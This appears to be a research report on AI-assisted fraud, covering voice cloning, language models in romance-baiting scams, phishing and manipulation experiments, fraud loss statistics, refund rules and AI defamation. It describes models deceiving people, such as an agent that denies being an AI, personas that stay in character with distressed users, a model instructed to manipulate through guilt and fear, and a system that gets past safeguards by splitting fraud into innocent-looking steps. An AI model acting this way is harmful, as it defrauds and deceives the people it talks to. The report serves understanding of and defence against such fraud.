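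Training hasn't reliably helped either. One study in the review found that practice improved detection, but *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that training changed listeners' brain responses but not their judgments. In the scam-call experiment, people who had taken a cybersecurity course misjudged an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips, hardly better than the group as a whole.

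### Which defences help

Calling the relative back on a known number is the best defence, because it works whether the voice is a clone, an actor or a recording. A Connecticut woman who heard her daughter sobbing "Mom" on the phone avoided losing $25,000 this way, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Woman Heard Daughter Sobbing 'Mom' on the Phone* (2026). The same call would have saved Del Mastro her $5,400. This call is hard to make while a man is shouting that the daughter will die if anyone hangs up, but someone else in the house may be able to make it, or to text the daughter from another phone.

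Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, suggests that families agree on a code word in advance. Her research finds that people become less guarded when a voice resembles one they know, and a code word gives them something else to check. It costs nothing, and a scammer can't find it on social media if the family never posts it. But it helps only if the family remembers it in a panic and has a chance to ask for it, which the kidnapping call didn't allow. A caller's refusal to let the relative answer is a reason to suspect fraud. Nobody seems to have tested how often code words work.

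Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping the caller talking with open-ended questions, because listeners judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. But their follow-up test had only 30 listeners and could not separate the effects of length and spontaneity. A scammer who uses voice conversion can improvise naturally, and a longer call gives him more time to apply pressure.

Companies could make cloning harder by checking that the speaker agrees to it. For example, a service can ask the speaker to read a new sentence aloud and compare it with the sample. In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, assessed six popular products. Four, including the ElevenLabs product that Barrington and colleagues used, only required users to tick a box saying they had the legal right to clone the voice. The other two had taken steps to make cloning without consent harder. Consent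 checks should stop casual misuse, but a determined scammer can switch to a company with weaker checks or run an open-weight voice model himself.

Automatic detectors can judge some features of a recording better than people can, but most are used after the call, when the money may be gone. Running a detector during every call would require software to listen to private conversations. It would also produce many false alarms, because calls that use a clone are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one call in 10,000 uses a clone and that a detector catches 95% of clones but wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. Out of a million calls, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so people would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

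A watermark is a signal that a company adds to the speech its system generates. People can't hear it, but software can detect it. A phone or platform with the right software can use it to identify that company's output with far fewer false alarms. But scammers can choose a generator that adds no watermark, so the lack of one doesn't show that a voice is real.

Detectors and watermarks are more promising against fake celebrity adverts than against phone calls, because a platform has the advert before anyone sees it. The platform can run a slower check, have a person review doubtful cases, and ask the celebrity's representatives whether the endorsement is real.

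## Can a language model win a stranger's trust and exploit it?

A scammer who clones a voice exploits the victim's trust in the person being imitated. A scammer with nobody to imitate has to build trust from scratch, usually by text over weeks, and a large language model can now do much of that writing. In experiments, people have trusted a model more than a human stranger, told chatbots personal details, and risked small bonuses after getting a model's advice. No experiment has tested whether a model can persuade people to hand over their savings, because such a test would be unethical.

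### Reasons, lies and manipulation

Suppose a woman wants a man she met online to put money into a fund. If she shows him the audited accounts and gives him a week to think, she is persuading him with reasons. If she sends him a forged statement of profits, she is deceiving him, because she is trying to make him believe something false. If she says it hurts that he still doesn't trust her, she is manipulating him, even if she really is hurt, because his guilt has no bearing on whether the fund is sound.

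*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists charm, exaggeration and guilt among manipulative tactics. Philosophers disagree about the boundaries of manipulation. Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) places it alongside the neighbouring concepts of rational persuasion, deception and coercion, while Akbulut and colleagues count deception as a special case of manipulation. Distinguishing the two helps anyone trying to stop fraud, because a fact-checker can catch a forged statement but may find nothing false in an appeal to guilt.

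*Interpersonal Manipulation* discusses an account on which a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards the manipulator thinks they should meet. A scammer who encourages a victim to fall in love fits this account, because the scammer knows the love has no basis. If the scammer uses a language model to do this, it doesn't matter on this account whether the model can intend anything, because the scammer who set it up intends the manipulation.

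### How romance-baiting works

In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster builds emotional trust with the victim over weeks, then steers them into a fake investment. The scam is also called "pig butchering", a name many researchers avoid because it dehumanises the victims. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the workers have been trafficked.

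*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of AI in these compounds. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders and 5 victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 held higher positions, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

The researchers divide the scam into three stages:

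- **Hook (contact).** Workers send huge numbers of opening messages, often pretending to have a wrong number. They ask about jobs, family and investments, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply.
- **Line (trust-building).** For weeks or months, a worker writes to the victim every day as an attractive, self-made person, and gradually brings up investing.
- **Sinker (extraction).** A senior colleague takes over and leads the victim to a fake trading platform, with the same invented profits and fees as the ones behind celebrity adverts. The victim can often withdraw a little at first, which makes the platform look genuine.

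In one division in Myanmar, about 260 of the roughly 300 staff (87%) worked on the first two stages. Gressel and colleagues conclude that 87% of the labour could be automated. That is a reasonable guess for work that consists of scripted text, but the figure comes from a single division. Splitting the work into stages seems to be common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic hand-overs.

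All 34 insiders interviewed after the researchers began asking about AI in late 2024 said that workers used ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply, translated messages into languages they didn't speak, or had a rough draft rewritten in the style of, for example, an upper-class professional. They used face-swapping software to get through short video calls. Some compounds were testing ways for one worker to run several chats at once, but nobody described a fully automated trust-building stage. Insiders said this was because trafficked workers still cost less than paying for a model.

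The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so the 34 are not a random sample of compounds. Still, they all agreed, which makes it very likely that this use of AI was routine.

### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could handle the trust-building stage alone. They recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community. Of the 32 who began the main study, 10 withdrew. The remaining 22 each texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each partner. The researchers told them that both partners were people.

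One partner was a person from the university with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a software agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It waited before replying, broke its answers into short messages, made small typing errors and went offline at night. It also kept a summary of each day's chat and restarted conversations that had lapsed. Both partners followed a week-long plan based on real scam playbooks, but offered friendship rather than romance.

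At the end, participants rated each partner on three standard questionnaires about trust and connection. The agent scored higher on average (p = 0.007, meaning a gap at least this large would appear only about 7 times in 1,000 if there were no real difference). The gap was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004). The gap for reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise, was not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

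On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. About 10 people (46%) did so for the agent and 4 (18%) for the human. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but give no p-value. The right test counts only people who installed an app for one partner but not the other. If all 4 who installed the human's app also installed the agent's, 6 people differed, all in the agent's favour, and the p-value is about 0.03. If just one of the 4 refused the agent, the p-value rises to 0.07, and if all 4 did, it rises to 0.18. The result therefore favours the agent, but it is much weaker evidence than the trust scores.

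The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app, while the agent recommended a productivity app that its persona had mentioned helping a friend improve two days earlier. Some participants may simply have preferred the productivity app. Both partners had also introduced themselves as part of the study team, so installing a free app for either of them was a small favour to a university researcher, which is a very different decision from sending savings to a trading site.

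The human partners were also a weak benchmark because, unlike real scammers, they didn't have months of practice or face beatings for missing a quota. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the agent, at least twice as many as to the human. One called it "a very good listener", and another described the conversations as almost addictive. The agent may have done better mainly because it was more attentive.

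The study does show that a model from early 2025 could pass as human for a week among educated people who had no reason to suspect it. When one participant asked about AI, the agent claimed to be typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. When it forgot someone's name, it apologised for being forgetful. After the researchers revealed that one partner was a machine, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so participants must have noticed some difference, but they didn't take it as a sign of a machine until the researchers gave them a hint that a scam victim wouldn't get.

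### Why the filters missed the conversations

Companies that build on language models often run a content filter, a second program that checks messages for harmful material. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters, from Meta, OpenAI and Google, on 250 romance-baiting conversations written by GPT-4.1. Experts on these scams checked a sample of the conversations. Each conversation covered seven days, with 30 to 50 messages a day, and stopped before anyone asked for money.

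The researchers report a detection rate of zero. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the conversations, Meta's 2.0% and Google's 1.6%, but every flag was a mistake. In one conversation, OpenAI's filter classified an affectionate joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment.

The filters judged one message at a time, and each message was harmless by itself. A scammer who asks how someone slept, remembers their sister's name or mentions a good week in the markets writes what a friend might write, and the harm comes from the plan behind the messages. Meta's filter caught 97.6% of invented tax scams, which contain threats and demands for payment, so it can recognise fraud that is visible in the text. The other two filters caught none, because their makers designed them to detect abuse rather than fraud.

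Gressel and colleagues propose software that checks whole conversations for fast-growing intimacy followed by talk of money. That should work better, but many honest couples also become close quickly and then discuss money. If a human takes over on a different app for the last stage, the company that supplies the model never sees the financial part.

Asking the model whether it is an AI is no safeguard either. The researchers gave their agent's persona to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked each model five versions of that question, 20 times per version. None of the 300 replies identified the model as an AI.

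### Getting people to talk about themselves

People will confide in a chatbot even when they know what it is. For *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues at King's College London randomly assigned 502 people to 12 chatbots, each pairing one of three open-weight models with one of four ways of behaving. The ordinary version just chatted. A direct version asked for personal details in every reply, a helpful version answered the user's question first and then asked, and a sympathetic version also offered emotional support, told short stories about other people and promised confidentiality. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot but not that the study was about privacy.

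All three inquisitive versions collected more personal information than the ordinary one. More than 90% of their users disclosed some, compared with 24% of people given a form asking for the same kinds of details. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, though some also mentioned their health or income.

The direct and helpful versions collected the most personal details, but users found them intrusive and often lied. The researchers confirmed that 40 participants had given false details, of whom 33 had used the direct or helpful version and only 4 the sympathetic one. Users trusted the sympathetic chatbot about as much as the ordinary one, and rated it the least risky of the three designed to collect their data. A scammer who wants to know whether someone is lonely and has savings would probably find fewer but truthful answers more useful.

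### Phishing emails and automated calls

Phishing means sending a message that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or giving up a password. It requires only a moment's trust, so researchers can test it more realistically than a romance scam. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), researchers sent emails to 112 participants. Between 30% and 44% clicked on links in emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people designed using expert rules. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), fully automated emails and emails by human experts each had a click rate of 54%, compared with 12% for a control group. The experiments differed in design, so they show only a rough trend, but by the end of 2024 a model could match human experts without their help.

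In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Twelve people (11%) clicked on a link, though with so few participants the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. The researchers call the twelve "compromised", but the link led only to an explanation of the study, and nobody lost money or a password. The experiment included no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show that AI made the messages more convincing. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. One who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

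Evidence on automated scam calls is thinner. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) showed that a voice agent could carry out the practical steps of common phone scams, and try again when a victim gave wrong information. The study didn't test whether the agent could convince anyone. In *ScamAgents*, Badhe (2025) built a system that remembers a conversation, adapts its tactics to the replies and turns its script into speech. It got past the models' safeguards by splitting the fraud into steps that looked innocent. But its victims were simulated, so the experiment couldn't show whether real people would become suspicious and hang up. These experiments make a convincing automated scam call plausible, but neither measured how often one would work.

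### Does more manipulation work better?

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran by far the largest of these experiments, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants stated a view on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. Some then discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to push them in one direction. Others read cards that argued for one side. Afterwards everyone could act on their view with what they believed was real money, for example by investing a small bonus.

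The researchers told the model either to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear or false urgency, or to pursue the same goal without deceiving. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was told not to deceive. Yet telling the model to manipulate often made it no more successful. Appeals to guilt and fear were even associated with people changing their minds less, although this may be because the model used them when people resisted.

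The model worked best in the investment task, where both versions changed more people's minds than the cards did and got more people to stake their bonus. Its results on supplements were weak, and the cards did better on one measure. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on almost every comparison.

A polite model with a hidden goal may do just as well as a pushy one, which would make it harder to catch scammers by their tactics. The experiment is a limited guide to fraud, though. The bonuses were tiny, and because the model was competing with a set of cards, the results can't show how it compares with a skilled human.

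### What companies see scammers doing

AI companies can read some of what scammers type into their products. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that every scam network the company had banned that year used AI mainly to work faster and on a larger scale, and that most requests were for simple tasks such as translation. One network invited people to an investment chat group in which half a dozen "investors" exchanged views. The network had written all their messages in Chinese and translated them in one block.

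The cases from 2026 show more automation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted those who clicked and sent them to Telegram, where human staff using ChatGPT pressed them to pay for a series of "missions". A second group posed as lawyers, offered to recover scam victims' money, and forged a New York bar membership card. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network that combined romance, investment and gambling scams. Its users also kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some of their chats mentioned escape attempts.

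Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the largest case. A studio based in China ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human, but about three in four profiles were personas run by Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep chatting. The studio hired real people for what the model couldn't do, such as live video calls. Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception, the same problem that made the filters fail. When some users disclosed serious illness or distress, the model stayed in character.

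In this case, software sustained thousands of relationships with hardly any human typing, which is more automation than any of the compound insiders described. But the studio was selling the conversations, and nothing in the case shows that a model has led someone all the way into a fake investment.

Companies see only how their own products are used, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable ones rather than typical misuse. OpenAI's only evidence of losses is the scammers' own claims, which it couldn't verify. It estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for fraud, but nobody outside the company can check that figure.

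### Which victims become worth the effort

Cheaper conversation changes who is worth defrauding. A scammer gains from pursuing a type of target if the average loss per paying victim is greater than

smallest worthwhile loss = c / p + e

where c is the cost of chatting with one target, p is the share of targets who end up paying, and e is the cost of the senior staff who extract the money from each one who pays.

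The numbers in this example are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A scam compound spends $30 a day on each worker, who keeps 20 conversations going and sends 30 messages a day in each. Each worker therefore sends 600 messages a day, at 5 cents each. Building trust takes 40 days, or 1,200 messages per target. One target in 50 pays, and extracting the money costs $200 per paying victim.

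| Who writes the messages | Cost per message | Cost per target | Smallest worthwhile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 5 cents | $60 | $3,200 |
| Model, expensive | 10 cents | $120 | $6,200 |
| Model, cheap | 0.5 cents | $6 | $500 |

With the expensive model, the compound is better off keeping its workers, as the insiders said. With the cheap one, it becomes worth pursuing people who could lose only $500 to $3,200, including students and pensioners with small savings. Sceptical people also become worth pursuing, because fewer targets have to pay. If a victim would lose $10,000, about one target in 163 has to pay to justify using a worker, but only about one in 1,630 to justify using the cheap model.

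Workers also have limited time, so they drop doubtful or slow targets early. A model can keep writing to all of them. At 600 messages a day per worker, the dating-app studio would have needed about 280 people to match its software, nearly the whole of the Myanmar division. Extracting the money still takes as much work, however, and as long as humans do it, a victim must have enough to lose to justify their time.

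### Cheaper or more convincing?

The view that AI mainly saves labour is better supported by what the insiders reported and most of what OpenAI has seen. OpenAI also found that how scammers reach their targets, such as through well-aimed advertisements, matters a good deal regardless of how much AI they use. In the 2024 phishing experiment, the automated emails only matched the experts' emails, so the gain was in cost.

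The evidence that AI also persuades better than people do comes mostly from experiments. Besides the trust scores from the week on WhatsApp, Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models out-persuaded political consultants and people paid to persuade. In one of these studies, the most important factor was how much factual material the model offered. That is worrying for fraud, because a scammer's model can invent its facts. But none of these studies compared a model with an experienced scammer, so it is plausible but undocumented that models are more persuasive than real criminals.

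In the example above, the cheap model reduces the smallest loss that makes a target worth pursuing from $3,200 to $500. If it also convinced twice as many targets, that figure would fall only slightly more, to $350, but the number of victims among those targets would double. Cheap labour therefore mostly makes more people worth targeting, while better persuasion raises the share of targets who pay.

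The two effects are also hard to separate. The participants who preferred the agent praised its patience and its interest in everything they said. A person with enough time can offer the same, but a scam compound could match that attention only by giving each worker fewer victims.

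## How much money is lost to AI-assisted fraud, and who bears the loss?

Americans whose internet-crime complaints mentioned AI reported losing $893 million in 2025. That was about 4% of all losses in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the bureau's first with a section on AI. The true cost of AI-assisted fraud could be much higher or lower, because the figure depends on what victims noticed and chose to mention.

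### What the FBI counted

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with total losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 (2.2%) were AI-related, and they accounted for 4.3% of the losses. The average loss was about $39,900 per AI-related complaint, compared with $20,700 for all complaints.

AI did not necessarily make each victim lose more. Investment fraud costs victims far more than most other crimes, whether or not AI is involved, and it made up 19.5% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Outside investment fraud, the averages were close, at $14,510 for AI-related complaints and $13,070 for the rest. If the AI-related complaints had involved ordinary losses for their type, the average would have been

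(0.195 × $118,500) + (0.805 × $13,070) ≈ $33,600

where $118,500 is the average for all investment complaints. The mix of crimes therefore explains about two-thirds of the gap. Most of the rest comes from investment complaints that mention AI, which averaged $145,100. People who lose a fortune may write longer accounts, and a longer account is more likely to mention AI. The calculation is rough, because the FBI's tables give no crime type for about 8,900 of the AI-related complaints.

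| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses to that crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Fake employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |

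In business email compromise, criminals pose as a boss or supplier to redirect a company's payments. Romance and confidence fraud includes fake family-emergency calls. Extortion produced the second-largest number of AI-related complaints but very little of the money lost, so a ranking by dollars leaves out much of the harm to people threatened with fake images.

### What "AI-related" means

The FBI labels a complaint AI-related when the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The definition doesn't require evidence that the criminal used AI, or that the fraud would have failed without it.

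Many victims, such as those who receive messages that scam workers have translated with a chatbot, have no reason to mention AI. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and the total of over $8 billion for investment fraud shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is probably true, but the gap doesn't show it, because complaints about frauds without AI would produce the same gap.

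Other victims may mention AI when the criminals didn't use it. Some may mistake an accomplice's voice for a clone. Others may report a fake trading program advertised as "AI-powered", which would fit the definition even if the scammers had written every word themselves. Since investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses, complaints like these could inflate the total considerably, but the published tables don't show whether the scammers used AI or only advertised it.

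The FBI's total leaves out losses that victims never report. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, estimates the true cost of online crime in 2025 at over seven times that total. The estimate for AI-enabled fraud is $6.3 billion, also about seven times the FBI's figure. beSpacific calls this "another" $6.3 billion, but the FBI's total already includes AI-related losses, so adding them would count them twice.

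Multiplying reported losses by seven also assumes that people who don't report fraud lose about as much as those who do, which is doubtful. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026), an Australian government report, cites a national survey in which almost 30% of people who had experienced a scam had no contact with an authority about it. The report warns against raising total losses by 30% to account for these people, because many of them probably lost little or nothing. It adds that shame may keep some victims of costly romance scams from coming forward.

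### Britain and Australia

Britain's and Australia's main fraud figures don't count AI-assisted fraud separately, but they show which kinds of fraud are growing. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banking industry's trade body, puts total losses in 2025 at £1.28 billion, 4% more than in 2024. Of this, £576.4 million was authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending the money. Those losses rose 19%, while cases rose 7%.

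Cloned voices don't seem to have driven the rise. Losses to criminals posing as bank staff or police fell to £55.5 million, the lowest since 2020, and losses to criminals posing as a company's chief executive fell to £5.6 million. The growth came from investment, romance, purchase and advance-fee scams, where losses all reached record highs. AI may well help criminals run these scams too. Impersonation losses may also have fallen without any drop in voice cloning, because banks now check whether a payee's name matches the account, which works better against impersonation than against fake investments. Some of the investment and romance losses recorded in 2025 come from scams that began years earlier.

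In Australia, reported scam losses rose 7.8% to A$2.18 billion in 2025, but they had been A$3.1 billion in 2022, before chatbots and voice cloning became widely available. Losses reported to Scamwatch, the government's reporting service, fell by about a third for scams that began with a phone call. The National Anti-Scam Centre suggests that AI has made scams harder to recognise, but only as one possible reason why fewer people report them. According to Information Age's *Australians are dodging scams but losing more money*, reports fell another 11% in the first half of 2026 while losses rose 1%.

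These totals can't be used to rank the three countries. The FBI relies on complaints and includes crimes such as ransomware, UK Finance counts cases its members have confirmed, and Australia combines five sources, removing duplicates where it can. But if AI had caused a general surge in fraud, the British and Australian totals would probably have risen faster than they did.

### Why vendors' percentages are weak evidence

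The British report has a foreword by employees of BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-detection software. They report a 62% rise in scam attempts in 2025 across nine financial institutions. The 7% rise in confirmed cases of authorised fraud, also in the report, is a better guide to how many people lost money.

An "attempt" in such data is usually something a company's software flagged. The number can rise because criminals try more often, or because the company improves its software or changes what counts as suspicious. Cheap AI-written messages could also multiply attempts without a proportional rise in victims. Vendors have a commercial reason to publish the most alarming figure, and outsiders can rarely check the data behind it.

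Forecasts are even weaker. The foreword predicts that AI agents will probably be criminals' "next force multiplier", but gives no number to check later. A numerical forecast needs a starting figure and a growth rate. The FBI didn't label complaints as AI-related before 2025, so its data can't yet provide a growth rate.

### Which age groups lose most

Older Americans lose the most to internet crime of all kinds, both in total and per complaint.

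| Age | Complaints | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

Complaints from people over 60 rose 37% in 2025 and their losses rose 59%, so AARP is right that losses went up by about 60%. The technology writer Molly White quotes the FBI's loss figure for 2024 as $4.885 billion, and the increase from that to $7.748 billion in 2025 is also 59%.

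People over 60 filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and reported 39% of the AI-related losses, an average of about $112,000 each. For internet crime as a whole, their shares were 20% and 37%. AI-related fraud doesn't seem to affect older people much more than other fraud does, though they may be less likely to notice when AI is used. Complainants don't have to give their age, so these shares are approximate.

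The rise among older people isn't universal. The losses that Australians aged 65 and over reported to Scamwatch fell 10.9% from 2024 to 2025, although Scamwatch's figures cover only a small part of the country's reported losses.

### When the bank has to refund the victim

American law gives little protection to people who are tricked into sending money themselves. The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a customer's liability for unauthorised electronic transfers, which generally means transfers that someone else made without permission. If a scammer uses a cloned voice to persuade a woman to read out her passcode and then empties her account, her bank will usually have to refund most of the money, but it usually owes her nothing if he persuades her to send the money herself. Bank wires mostly fall outside the Act.

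Since October 2024, Britain has required banks and payment firms to refund victims of most authorised push payment fraud. The rule covers consumers, small charities and very small businesses, up to £85,000 per claim, and the firms that sent and received the money share the cost. A firm can deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent. Seers reported for Reuters in June 2026 that no other country had made such refunds mandatory.

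The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which oversees the rule, reports that victims got back 88% of the money in qualifying claims over the first 18 months, or £316 million. This is a share of the money, although Computer Weekly describes it as a share of the victims. It excludes almost a third of the 438,300 claims, which didn't qualify. The rule covers only domestic transfers between different firms, so the figure also leaves out fraud involving payments abroad or between two accounts at the same bank. In the banks' broader figures for 2025, victims recovered £354.3 million (61%) of the £576.4 million lost, leaving them with losses of about £222 million.

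Deborah Del Mastro, who wired $5,400 to Mexico during the fake kidnapping call, would not have qualified for a refund under the British rule, because her payments went abroad. The rule would also do little for many of the investors in the FBI's data, because it doesn't cover cryptocurrency transfers. Complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for between 74% and 83% of the AI-related losses, depending on which FBI table one uses. Even for a domestic bank transfer, the average AI-related investment loss of $145,100, about £108,000, would exceed the rule's limit.

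The regulator sees no sign that guaranteed refunds have made people careless, as critics feared, because firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. This is limited evidence, since customers could become somewhat less careful and still meet the standard for a refund. An independent review, described in Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026), offers better evidence. It found lower fraud losses and a net benefit in the policy's first year.

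That finding and the 19% rise in the banks' figures can both be true if the growth came mainly from payments the rule doesn't cover. Which?, a British consumer organisation, points to sharp increases in fraud involving international transfers and transfers within the same bank. Criminals may have moved to payments that firms have less reason to stop, although the overall figures aren't enough to prove this.

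A refund moves the loss from the victim to the banks, which can pass it on to all their customers, while the criminal keeps the money. Victims who get no refund may lose more than they originally paid. At the Consumer Action Law Centre, an Australian legal and debt-advice service, 32% of callers who had lost money to scams in late 2025 said that a bank or lender was holding them liable for continuing debts linked to the scam, and 28% had a related tax debt. Victims who try to recover their money may also be defrauded again. Americans who reported these recovery scams in 2025 had lost $1.4 billion, though that total may include money lost to the first fraud.

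### Phone companies and platforms

Only banks and payment firms have to refund British victims, although UK Finance says 66% of authorised push payment fraud starts online and another 17% through phone networks. The banks it represents want others to share the cost of refunds, and its percentages don't show which channels account for most of the money lost. In Australia, the median loss reported to Scamwatch was A$3,800 when the scammer telephoned and A$400 when contact was online.

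Australia has done more to regulate phone companies. They must detect and block scam calls and texts, and they reported blocking 492.7 million calls and 153.5 million texts in 2025. Three companies paid penalties totalling more than A$4 million for breaking separate rules meant to prevent the theft of mobile numbers. In 2025, losses from phone scams fell while losses from online scams rose 21.8%. Blocking may have pushed criminals online, where a voluntary code applied, but other changes could also explain the shift.

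Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025 to impose duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms. By March 2026, the government hadn't designated any of those industries, so the duties didn't yet apply. The Consumer Action Law Centre's *Wrong direction* describes the law as "gathering dust". Choice's *Scams getting worse where new protections won't apply* says criminals are moving to online methods of contact that the framework won't cover.

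Platforms may also earn money from the fraud. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had projected in internal documents that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only if its systems estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud, and charged higher rates to suspected fraudsters below that threshold. The higher rates were meant to deter these advertisers, but also earned Meta more from each suspicious advert that ran.

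A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it included many legitimate adverts, but he gave no corrected figure. The estimate covered all of Meta's markets and included adverts for banned goods as well as scams, so it doesn't show how much the company earned from fraud, let alone from adverts made with AI.

Even a much lower figure would give platforms a reason to tolerate suspicious advertisers, because the platform receives the fee and the victim or the bank bears the loss. Platforms can also do more to stop these advertisers. In a trial described by UK Finance, sharing banks' intelligence with a major platform increased its detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%. Platforms can reply that only the bank sees the payment, and that banks would check less carefully if someone else paid for their mistakes. Those are good arguments against making platforms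 pay the whole refund, but not against making them pay part of it when they sold the advert. UK Finance wants the government to make platforms contribute financially, and wants Ofcom, the communications regulator, to impose tougher duties on the largest ones. For now, the reimbursement rule gives a British bank that refunds a customer deceived by a scam advert no claim against the platform that sold it.

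## How are private people defamed with AI, and who counts as the publisher?

A false accusation can make people lose their job or business. The usual legal remedy is a defamation suit, which fits cases where someone has forged a recording, provided the victim can find the forger. It is much harder to use when a chatbot has made up the accusation and no person chose the words.

### What the victim has to prove

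Under American law, a person suing for defamation generally has to prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them, communicated it to someone else, was at fault, and caused damage. Lawyers call the communication "publication", even if it is only an email to one colleague. An insult or an opinion usually doesn't count as a statement of fact.

States differ on whether a plaintiff must prove damage. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Delaware judge Adams (2026) explains that Delaware presumes damage for some kinds of accusation, while Tennessee requires evidence of it, though evidence of humiliation or emotional distress is enough.

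The standard of fault depends on who the victim is. A private person usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant didn't take reasonable care to get the facts right. A public figure, such as a political candidate, has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The evidence of actual malice must be clear and convincing, and if the defendant is a company, it must show that the particular people responsible for the publication had that state of mind.

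English law has no actual-malice rule and makes the defendant prove that the statement was true, but the claimant must show serious harm to their reputation.

### The Pikesville recording

On January 17, 2024, a recording began to circulate in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks in private. The voice complained about Black students and their test-taking abilities. The recording appeared on an Instagram account about crime with 261,000 followers, among other places, according to *‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025).

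Eiswert received threats of violence and had to leave the school temporarily. He denied ever saying or thinking such things. WMAR's *Man sentenced for framing school principal with AI, federal trial still pending* reports that he believed from the start that someone had used AI, and that he named the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, as the likely culprit. The two men had been discussing Darien's poor work performance, according to Fortune (2024).

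Police alleged that Darien had used the school's internet connection to search for AI tools and had sent emails about the recording, GZERO Media reports. They arrested him on April 25, more than three months after the recording appeared.

The original charges against Darien included theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness. In April 2025, he accepted a deal on a single misdemeanour, disrupting school operations, which did not cover the harm the recording did to Eiswert. He entered an Alford plea, which Newsday explains as acknowledging the evidence without directly admitting guilt, and a judge sentenced him to four months in jail.

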